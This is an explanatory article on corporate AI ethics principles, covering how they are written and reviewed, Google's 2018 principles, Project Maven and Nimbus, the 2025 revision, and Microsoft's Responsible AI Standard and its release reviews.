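# Corporate AI ethics principles: how they are written, taught to staff and applied to deployment decisions

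## What corporate AI ethics principles are and how they are meant to work

Corporate AI ethics principles are short public statements of the values and limits that a company says govern its work on artificial intelligence. Microsoft adopted six in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google and the German software maker SAP published theirs the same year, and many other companies have done so since. Companies write their principles voluntarily and can revise them at any time. The larger companies have written internal rules, trained staff and set up reviews that a product must pass before release, all to carry out their principles. Critics doubt that these measures change much of what the companies build and sell.

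### Four kinds of document

The principles themselves give engineers little practical guidance. The principle that AI systems should treat people fairly, for example, does not specify which measurements to take or what result would be good enough. A longer company document, the internal standard, should supply those answers, but some standards stay close to the wording they are supposed to explain. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), which followed the drugmaker AstraZeneca for twelve months, reproduces the company's expansion of the word "fair". Staff are to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and to treat people equitably in a system's design, process and outcomes, but an engineer would still have to guess what result is good enough.

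A usage policy is written for customers and lists what they and their users may not do with the company's AI. It is legally binding because the company writes it into its terms of service or model licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. The policies differed widely, with Anthropic listing 69 prohibited uses and the start-up Writer 14. A company can also vary the rules by customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers.

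People often confuse AI ethics principles with frontier safety frameworks, which are separate documents. In a framework, a developer specifies a level of dangerous capability, such as useful help with making biological weapons, and commits to stronger protections if a model reaches it. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Frameworks cover what the most powerful models can do, while principles cover everything a company makes, including simple products, and whom it sells to.

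### From principle to launch

Companies usually give the drafting to a mixed group of legal, policy, research and engineering staff. At Microsoft this was the Aether committee, and Eric Horvitz, its long-time chair, describes its work on his website (*Aether Committee*). AstraZeneca held internal workshops and consulted outside experts before its board published five principles in November 2020. Google began drafting its principles in 2017, according to its *AI Principles 2021 Progress Update* (2021). Outside advisers can have little influence on the process. Google's 2019 external council consisted of unpaid volunteers who could make only non-binding recommendations, and the company dissolved it after nine days, according to *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025).

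Companies write principles for different reasons. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) links the growth of the AI ethics field to the "techlash" of the late 2010s, when the public lost trust in technology companies after scandals over personal data and disinformation. AstraZeneca wanted to guide its staff, strengthen its brand and prepare for coming legislation. Critics suspect that companies want to delay regulation. One company can have all these motives at once, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) includes arguments against sorting companies into the sincere and the cynical.

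After setting its principles, the company writes its internal standard and trains staff to apply it. Product teams submit their work to a pre-release review, where ethics staff or a committee approve it, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. An executive responsible for the product then decides whether to launch it. After launch, the company monitors how customers use the product and enforces the usage policy.

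Suppose a company sells recruiting software, and a team there builds a feature that ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with those of past hires. The company's principles commit it to fairness. To meet that commitment, its internal standard requires the team to compare how often men and women reach the top tenth of the ranking and remove any gap above a fixed size before launch. An engineer who has taken the training recognises that a hiring feature needs review and files the form. The reviewers find that the feature marks down applicants with career breaks, most of them women, and approve it on condition that the team fixes this and tests again. The vice-president in charge agrees to delay the launch by six weeks. Some months later, the company suspends a customer that has been rejecting applicants without human review, which the usage policy forbids.

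The same feature can also reach the market unchanged. The drafters may leave "fairness" undefined, and the standard may then require a test without defining a passing result. The engineer may see the feature as only a sorting tool and never file the form. The reviewers may get the case two weeks before an announced launch date, or have only advisory power, and the vice-president may overrule them. A customer may ignore the usage policy, and a malicious actor certainly will, but the company may not be monitoring how the feature is used.

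Much of the trouble that ethics staff describe in interviews arises around the launch decision. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, most of them with ethics staff, and found that concerns that might delay a launch risked going unaddressed. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 ethics staff for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) and found that they lacked authority over the product. They could persuade a product team by presenting a request as a matter of regulatory compliance or product quality, but had much less success with concerns that fitted neither description.

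### Which values recur

The values differ little from one organisation to the next, at least in name. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidelines worldwide by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), gathered 84 documents, 88 per cent of them issued after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 between them, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The review identified eleven values, of which five appeared in more than half of the documents and none appeared in all of them.

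| Value | Documents (of 84) | How readings diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, or who is responsible for it |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Reducing bias, respecting diversity, or giving people a way to appeal a decision |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Harm as discrimination, invasion of privacy or bodily injury; less often as loss of skills or trust |
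| Responsibility | 60 | Resting with developers, designers, institutions or the industry |
| Privacy | 47 | A value to uphold or a right to protect, through technical design, research or law |

Beneficence, or promoting good, came next with 41 documents, then freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

The documents agree more on the names of the principles than on their content. Jobin and colleagues found that they diverged on what a principle means, why it matters, which issues and actors it covers, and how to put it into practice. Some of these differences varied with the type of issuer. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Companies also wrote less about discrimination than about fairness and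 bias. Some principles conflict with each other. For example, a developer who wants larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias will find it harder to give individuals control over their own data. The guidelines did not make clear which principle should take priority.

The vocabulary has also changed since 2019. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles published on OpenAI's website up to July 2025. "Safe" and its variants occurred 687 times in 2024 alone. A company may therefore make similar commitments without calling them ethics.

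### Mittelstadt's objection

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this consensus was worth little by itself. The lists resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), which have influenced doctors and research committees. Mittelstadt attributed that influence to supports that medicine has and AI development lacks, and named four of them.

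The first difference is in common aims. Doctors and patients want broadly the same thing, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its duty to shareholders, and the people its product affects, like the job applicants in the example above, are often not even its customers. Hospitals have budgets too, and private firms develop drugs, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation in medicine stops the pursuit of profit from overriding patients' welfare. This difference still holds. If the public interest carried weight of its own inside AI companies, the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed would not need to present it as compliance or quality control.

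Medicine also has a long professional history, and much of its ethics developed in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never meet the people they harm, and share no comparable account of what a good practitioner does. This gap has narrowed a little as companies have hired specialists in AI ethics and some have begun to use past decisions as precedents. Microsoft's reviewers consult earlier decisions when a new case arrives, according to Horvitz's website. But unlike the Tuskegee study, which any medical school can teach, those precedents belong to one company.

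The third support is a set of proven methods for putting principles into practice. A principle has to become a norm for a type of case and then a requirement for a particular system, and each step involves a moral choice that agreement on the principle does not settle. Two people who both endorse fairness can disagree over whether a hiring tool should select men and women at equal rates or have the same error rate for both. Medicine has ethics committees and professional boards to work through such questions. As of 2019, most methods for building values into software had been tried only in universities. There are now many methods, including bias tests, impact assessments, audits and model cards (short public descriptions of a model's intended uses and limits), but there is still little proof that they work. Wilfley and colleagues report from the literature that toolkits tend to be too general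 to help or too rigid to fit the case. Mökander and Floridi list measuring actual outcomes among the main difficulties of ethics audits in large companies.

Accountability has changed the most. A software engineer expelled by a professional body can go on working, whereas a negligent doctor can lose a licence and face a malpractice suit. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which ethics codes had no discernible effect on misconduct unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Since Mittelstadt's paper, the European Union has passed its AI Act, which bans some uses and requires checks on high-risk systems before sale. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act and California's SB 53 also increasingly require frontier safety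 frameworks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). These laws cover the gravest capabilities and a list of sensitive uses. Data protection and other general laws cover some of the rest, but a company still answers mainly to itself for much of what it promises in its principles. Mittelstadt had proposed licensing individual developers of high-risk systems, but the new laws put duties on companies and do not license individuals.

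### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists of organisations call it decoupling when an organisation's stated policies and formal structures do not shape what it does. Ali and colleagues describe two forms. In policy-practice decoupling, staff disregard the rule, for example by shipping a product without the review the company requires. In means-ends decoupling, every team files the required form, but the products come out much as they would have anyway. This second form is harder to detect, and Ali and colleagues think it is likely in AI ethics, partly because the outcomes are so hard to measure.

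Critics who accuse a company of ethics washing mean that it publishes principles to win trust or avert regulation without changing its conduct, much as a "greenwashing" company advertises a concern for the environment. Biddle and colleagues reviewed the definitions in use and found that they share two elements, a public signal of ethical commitment and conduct or intentions that do not match it. They prefer to judge by conduct, which outsiders can at least sometimes observe. On their account, a company that behaves badly but makes no ethical claims is not ethics washing.

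Decoupling can happen without deceit, because the release schedule may take priority over the principles even when the executives who publish them and the staff who apply them are sincere. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes a separate term, ethics suppression, for oversight that formally exists but loses its influence under competitive pressure. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns of the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused the word.

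### How to tell whether a principle had an effect

Biddle and colleagues borrow a definition of power from political science, as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. By the same test, a principle had an effect if it led the company to make a different decision than it otherwise would have. The company might have refused a sale, delayed a launch, or added a safeguard that the product team had not planned. A training course or review committee counts as an effect only if it changes a decision.

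It is hard to establish what a company would have done without a given principle. It may drop a product because it sold badly, because lawyers foresaw a suit, or because journalists had found out about it. The evidence that the principle changed the decision is stronger when the decision cost the company money, when the law allowed the alternative, when internal records cite the principle before any public outcry, or when a rival without such a principle went ahead. But even if the principle did change the company's decision, the buyer can still get the same product from a seller that hasn't adopted it.

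Outsiders seldom have evidence for any of this. According to Horvitz's website, reviews led Microsoft to decline or limit some customer engagements, but the site names no customers, so outsiders cannot check what else influenced those decisions. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their usage policies. People who know often cannot talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Some effects leave no record even inside the company, because a team that expects a refusal may never propose the feature.

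Biddle and colleagues suggest asking a company whether its ethics office can refuse a project and whether it has ever done so. If a company that advertises its ethics will not answer, they consider this a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not a conclusive one. Otherwise, outsiders depend on leaks, lawsuits, staff protests and the company's own announcements, which tend to reveal scandals and refusals that make the company look good more than routine reviews.

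## Google's 2018 principles and their revision in 2025

Google published its AI ethics principles on 7 June 2018, after three months of staff protest over a military contract. The principles set out seven objectives and listed four kinds of application, including weapons, that the company said it would not pursue. Google set up internal reviews to apply the principles to products, research papers and customer deals. It dropped the list of applications in February 2025.

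### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The software labelled buildings and other objects to help Air Force analysts identify targets, according to The Intercept (2019). Google kept the work quiet until journalists revealed it in March 2018. It told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks later showed that senior executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year and lead to other defence contracts.

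More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project. It also asked the company to "draft, publicize, and enforce a clear policy" against building warfare technology (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). At least a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told its staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google published the principles six days later.

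Google says that Jen Gennai, who later ran the review team, drafted the principles in 2017 with a group from several disciplines. According to Fortune (2018), staff first heard about new ethical principles in April 2018, when the company was trying to calm the protest. Both accounts can be true, but Google has not published the 2017 draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentioned weapons before the petition did.

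Google changed course when it left Maven, giving up legal work and revenue that its executives wanted. It announced that decision before it published its principles, so the principles cannot explain it. Google was responding to pressure from staff, and the principles turned its concession on one contract into a general rule.

Google's withdrawal may have slowed Maven for a time, but the Pentagon got the technology from other suppliers. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told employees by email that an unnamed technology company would take over Google's work on Maven. The Intercept reported that the company would run some of this work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, an arrangement Google's internal ethics review had approved. The data company Palantir later became central to the programme, and Bateman and Manson discuss its rise in *Inside the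 Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). According to Lawfare, Maven's software reportedly supported the US war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that after the protest the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Her account appears in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

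### What the 2018 text ruled out

Under the seven objectives, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the other principles. The objectives resemble lists that other companies and governments were publishing at the time. The second part was more unusual because it named things that Google would not "design or deploy".

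The weapons clause also covered any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". Its scope depends on how "principal" and "directly" are read. A program that sorts drone footage is mainly for analysis, and a person still decides whether to fire. Google had described its Maven work as "non-offensive", so it could have argued that Maven complied. A stricter reader would answer that helping an analyst find a target directly facilitates injury. The wording allows either reading, so the answer depended on whoever reviewed the deal.

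The surveillance clause ruled out technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but Google did not name the norms. Governments disagree about how much bulk data collection or public face recognition is acceptable, so a customer whose own law permits a practice can say that no accepted norm forbids it. Kelleher (2018) called Google's pledge vague in the headline of *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

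The other two clauses also had exceptions. Google would not pursue technology likely to cause "overall harm", but it would accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also ruled out technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A product with a lawful purpose could still be allowed under that clause, even if a customer was likely to abuse it.

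Under one of the objectives, reviewers were also to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. This distinction helps to explain how basic computing for Maven could pass a review when Google was giving up the image-recognition work. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

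In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, Bloomberg reported. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold, so it is hard to know how much the principles contributed to the decision.

### How a review worked

When Google announced the principles, it founded a Responsible Innovation team of about half a dozen full-time employees. By December 2018 Google had three groups in place. The Responsible Innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and human rights specialists, ran daily operations and made the initial assessments. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies. A council of senior executives, later named the Advanced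 Technology Review Council, took the hardest cases.

Any employee could ask for a review of a product, a research paper or a partnership. The central team also checked planned research and customer deals for risky projects that should be reviewed, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Still, the system relied heavily on product teams asking for reviews. As late as 2022, Google described a review before launch as something a team "can request".

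Reviewers first identified the principles that applied and looked for similar cases in a library of past decisions. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares this to case law. They then gave the project a risk rating, which, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, focused on how much people and society might be affected if a product failed or did not exist.

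When the reviewers found a medium or high risk, they worked with the product team to reduce it. They might ask for tests on users from different backgrounds, or for a model card. They could also consult outside specialists. They then approved the project, approved it with conditions or recommendations, or refused it. If the decision affected several products, it went to the executive council, which could order major changes or stop the project. The council's ruling could serve as a precedent.

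Google Cloud, which sells to businesses and governments, had two committees of its own. One reviewed products in development. The other reviewed early-stage deals for custom AI, and its four senior executives had to agree unanimously, so any one of them could hold up a sale. That gave each member more authority over a deal than most of the ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had over a product. But the executives with the final say came from the company's product, research and business sides, and they also had to consider its commercial interests.

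### What the reviews changed

Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and "hundreds" in the first year. By 2022 it was reporting "thousands" since 2019, and more than 200 employees worked full-time on putting responsible AI practices into effect. The process was busy, but these figures don't measure how often it changed a project.

Google never published a running total of refusals in these updates. In December 2018 it said that most cases fitted the principles and that it had held back "a small number" of product uses. In 2022 it reported that reviews requiring model cards or similar documentation for datasets had risen by 68 per cent in a year, but gave no starting figure. An outsider judging the system would want to know how many projects reviewers refused or changed, how often executives overruled them, and how many risky projects never came to review.

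In 2018 Google Cloud's reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let any customer add face recognition to its own software. The executive council agreed to hold it back until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions. Google later released a much narrower tool that identifies celebrities in professional video, and sold it only to vetted media companies.

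Other early reviews had milder results. Researchers working on visual speech recognition, which reads words from lip movements, had to explain how it could help disabled people and which limits made it harder to misuse. Google added guidelines on inclusive machine learning for AutoML, a service that customers use to train their own models. The guidelines may have helped some customers, but Google reported no change in what customers built.

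Google's reviewers considered a paper on a text-to-speech system that could adapt to new voices with little extra training. They worried that criminals might use it to imitate a particular person or defeat voice-based security. They allowed its publication, partly because listeners could still tell the samples from real speech. But they decided against releasing the models or the code, according to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, and the executive council later made that a company-wide policy.

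Credit scoring is the best evidence that Google gave up business because of a principle. In 2019 Cloud's product committee concluded that a tool for judging creditworthiness, built with the data and methods of the time, could disadvantage people by gender or race. It cited the principle on unfair bias and reaffirmed the decision in mid-2020. The deal committee then turned down many proposed custom credit projects, and Cloud stopped developing such systems until it could reduce the risks. The law did not forbid Google or its competitors from selling these products, customers wanted them, and Google described no public outcry that forced the decision. This account is Google's own and omits the customers' names and the value of the deals.

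Competitors' products could also lead Google to loosen a restriction. When Google tested its image generators Parti and Imagen internally in 2022, it blocked all images of people because reviewers were concerned about deepfakes and stereotypes. Employees complained, especially because similar models from other companies had no such limit. Researchers then found a way to block only photorealistic faces, and Google relaxed the rule. It still declined to release Imagen to the public that year because of the biases it had found, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Cloud customers got access to later versions from 2023.

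### Disputes inside the company

In December 2018 Google promised an external advisory group to complement its internal reviews. It announced the group's eight members in late March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google then dissolved the group before it had met, telling Vox that the group could not work as intended in the current environment. Google's reviewers continued to consult outsiders when they chose to. For example, the non-profit consultancy BSR assessed the celebrity recognition tool and suggested limits that the product team adopted.

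A more damaging dispute involved the company's own researchers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, which studied the harms of AI and was separate from the Responsible Innovation team. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes how the company brought its responsible AI teams together that month under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. Samy Bengio, who had overseen Gebru and Mitchell's group, resigned in April, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021).

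Google's progress update for 2021 refers to Gebru only as "a prominent researcher". After her departure, the company changed its process for reviewing research papers and assigned personnel specialists to sensitive departures. That year the executive council also took up large language models, the subject of the dispute in which Gebru had lost her job. It allowed cautious research but required a full review under the principles before Google launched any such model.

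That rule came under pressure after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported that in March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended against launching Bard, the company's competing chatbot. Google launched it that month. Gennai told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it launched.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google staff objected, as they had to Maven, but this time Google kept the contract. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-in protests at its offices. Google maintained that the work did not involve highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

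Before Google signed the contract with Israel, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that its services could contribute to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to internal documents reported by the New York Times in December 2024. Further documents, described by The Intercept in May 2025, showed that Google expected to see little of what Israel did with the technology and had limited rights to restrict that use. BSR had advised the company not to give the Israeli military machine-learning tools.

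Two of the 2018 clauses, on surveillance and on human rights, covered these concerns, and the staff responsible for raising such concerns did so before the signing. Google went ahead on terms that made it hard to check for a breach. It could argue that the clauses did not apply because it was selling general-purpose services for a lawful purpose, and the text allows that reading. Under that reading, however, the clauses offered little protection in sales where a company knows least about how its services will be used.

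### The review team moves

Google reorganised its reviewers twice in two years. In 2022 it moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity and called this a sign of maturity. In early 2024 Gennai left the team, and Google transferred 90 per cent of its members to the trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted whether the company could still follow its principles. The transfer may have brought reviewers closer to the staff who enforce product rules, but it ended the separate team that Google had created for the principles. Without figures on refusals before and after the transfer, outsiders cannot tell whether reviews became weaker.

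### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table pairs each part of the 2018 text with its nearest equivalent in Google's *AI Principles*.

| 2018 | 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Socially beneficial: go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Almost nothing |
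| Avoid unfair bias, particularly by race, gender, income and other listed traits | Use testing and safeguards to avoid unfair bias | No list of traits |
| Safety: cautious design, testing and monitoring | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards | No mention of caution; more on security research |
| Accountability: feedback, explanations, appeal and human control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback | No explanations or appeal |
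| Privacy: notice, consent and control over data | Promote privacy and security | No notice or consent; intellectual property added |
| Scientific excellence and open inquiry | Scientific method, open inquiry and "rapid iteration" | Speed added |
| Available for uses that accord with the principles | Tools that empower others to innovate | No commitment to limit harmful uses by others |
| No technology likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | No separate exclusion | Only the general weighing of benefits and risks remains |
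| No weapons | No equivalent | Removed |
| No surveillance that violates accepted norms | No equivalent | Removed |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight to align with international law and human rights | An exclusion became an aim |

The 2025 principles still call for weighing benefits against risks, but they no longer rule out any application. An employee who objected to a weapons project in 2019 could point to a specific prohibition and ask why it did not apply. Under the 2025 text, the same employee has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and executives decide how much each counts. The line on human rights is broader in one respect, because it no longer depends on a product's purpose. However, it calls for oversight that aligns with both "user goals" and international law, without explaining what happens when a customer's goals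 conflict with that law.

James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning the deleted list. They wrote that AI had developed from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should help to "support national security".

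The first two reasons explain why Google might want shorter principles, but not why it removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. The risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, which the company now follows, sets out a process and prohibits no uses. The argument from competition does apply to weapons. If democracies need advanced AI for their defence, a company that refuses to supply it may leave them worse off, and Maven had shown that the Pentagon would buy elsewhere. Someone who accepts this could still want Google to refuse some uses, such as weapons that choose targets without human control, but the 2025 text does not exclude them.

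Critics said the change undid a commitment that staff and the public had relied on. Mitchell told Bloomberg that the revision erased the work of ethics researchers and activists at Google, and that the company would probably now deploy technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch argued that voluntary principles could not replace binding law, because a company is free to drop its own red lines. Google broke no rule by revising the text, since in 2018 it had promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

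The revision's effect is easier to see in later contracts. Nolan reported that Google agreed in 2026 to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google might have signed under the 2018 principles too, by treating Gemini as a general-purpose tool, but its reviewers would have had to explain why the weapons clause did not apply.

### Governance in 2026

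Google still presents the principles as the basis of its reviews. In 2018 it called them "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) calls the current principles "north star standards" that guide research, product development and business decisions.

Google's system for applying its principles has become more specialised. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes written policies, tests, safeguards, expert reviews before launch and monitoring afterwards. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models. Products built on those models go through central risk reviews and separate forums for different kinds of application. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities)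 but does not approve launches. The Advanced Technology Review Council no longer appears among the governance forums.

Much of this work concerns what a model might do when people use it. In 2025, Google's specialists ran more than 350 exercises in which they tried to make its systems produce harmful content, and the company also had outside organisations test Gemini 3. Such tests can catch dangerous outputs that the 2018 reviewers, working from a form and a discussion, might have missed. They do not cover whether Google should sell to a particular army or police force. The report's account of governance describes no equivalent of Cloud's old deal committee and does not say how many launches reviewers delayed or refused.

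## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and its release reviews

Microsoft applies its AI ethics principles through its internal Responsible AI Standard and the reviews required before a product's release. It wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 for its own staff and published the second in June 2022, so outsiders can read in detail what it asked of product teams. The company redesigned the Standard in 2026. It now reports doing thousands of reviews a year but does not say how many ended in a refusal.

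### From a principle to a requirement

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states each of the six principles in one sentence and adds a broad question about how to apply it. For fairness, the sentence is "AI systems should treat all people fairly", and the question is how a system might allocate opportunities, resources and information fairly. Neither gives an engineer anything to test. Microsoft decided that its 2019 Standard was also too vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers then spent about a year writing the second version.

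The 2022 Standard breaks each principle into goals, and each goal into numbered requirements. Some requirements apply to every AI system. Before development starts, a team must complete an Impact Assessment, which describes how the system could affect people and society, and get its reviewers' approval. The team must update the assessment at least once a year and before each new release stage.

One fairness goal is that a system should provide "a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups". The table lists the requirements that Microsoft (2022) set for this goal. The right-hand column shows what a team building speech-to-text software might produce, with invented figures.

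| Step | Requirement | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the groups | Identify groups at risk of worse service, including combinations of traits | A list in the Impact Assessment that includes older women with a regional accent |
| Check the data | Assess whether the datasets include these groups, and collect more data to close gaps | A count of recordings for each group, before and after new collection |
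| Set release criteria | For each measure, set a maximum difference between groups and any minimum level for all | No group above 10 errors per 100 words, and no gap above 3 |
| Test and rework | Evaluate the system, then reconsider the design where a group misses the target | Test results and a record of the trade-offs |
| Explain what remains | Document any factors that justify a remaining gap | An analysis of background noise in the recordings |
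| Inform customers | Publish the groups that may get worse service and the gaps that may exceed the target | A Transparency Note, Microsoft's public document on a service's limits |

Microsoft developed these steps after academics found in March 2020 that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech. The company hired a sociolinguist, collected more data, and wrote the method into the Standard.

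An engineer can learn from these requirements what to measure, which was not possible from AstraZeneca's expansion of the word "fair". But each team still chooses its own target, so one team could allow a gap of 3 errors and another a gap of 15, and both would meet the requirement to set one. There is a good reason for this, since a single figure for the whole company would hardly suit both speech recognition and medical imaging. However, the strictness of the rule then depends on the team and its reviewers.

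A team that misses its target can still launch. The fairness goal requires the team to rework the design and tell customers about any gap that remains, but the team doesn't have to close that gap before launch. Microsoft concedes in the Standard that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and tells the team to consult a lawyer. The goals on human oversight and on making systems understandable similarly require a team whose system falls short to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the problem until the team can fix it.

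The requirement that a system be fit for its purpose is firmer. If evidence shows that a system does not work for an advertised use, the team must either make it work for that use, remove the use from its customer materials and warn existing customers, or discontinue the system. Reviewers can also hold up a project by withholding approval, and under most of the Standard a system is stopped only if they decide to stop it.

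### The 2026 redesign

Microsoft wrote the 2022 Standard for AI systems with fairly fixed uses. The company added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and later issued guidance on products that retain information about their users or operate a computer for them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a new structure that brings these additions together.

The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom work for customers, and distinguishes between models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its websites and products.

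Within the Developer Chapter, core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances. For example, a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers them must meet the core requirements for applications and also follow the Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires teams to prevent humanlike behaviour and set boundaries that keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, with stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft can revise such a policy without rewriting the rest of the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives this flexibility as a main reason for the redesign.

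More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, and Microsoft also consulted outside experts. Its staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to test whether the structure would still work as regulation changed. In 2022 the company justified the Standard by pointing to the absence of such laws, but it now also presents the Standard as a way to comply with them.

Some of Microsoft's firmest limits on AI use come from legislation. The company keeps a list of Restricted Uses, which its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines as uses subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. Microsoft added to the list when the EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. Reviewers can now refuse a social scoring product on legal grounds alone.

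The 2026 report describes the new structure but does not reproduce the requirements. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether a team that misses a fairness target must still publish the gap, or whether that rule has become stricter.

### Who decides

The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, writes the policies, assigns responsibilities and runs reviews of the riskiest uses. It works with division leads, who put its policies into practice, and with "champions", employees in the product groups who help their colleagues meet the Standard. Microsoft started the champions programme in 2020. It also trains staff across the company in responsible AI.

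Each division has a corporate vice-president who is accountable for following the policies. These executives sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The board committee responsible for environmental, social and public policy receives regular progress reports.

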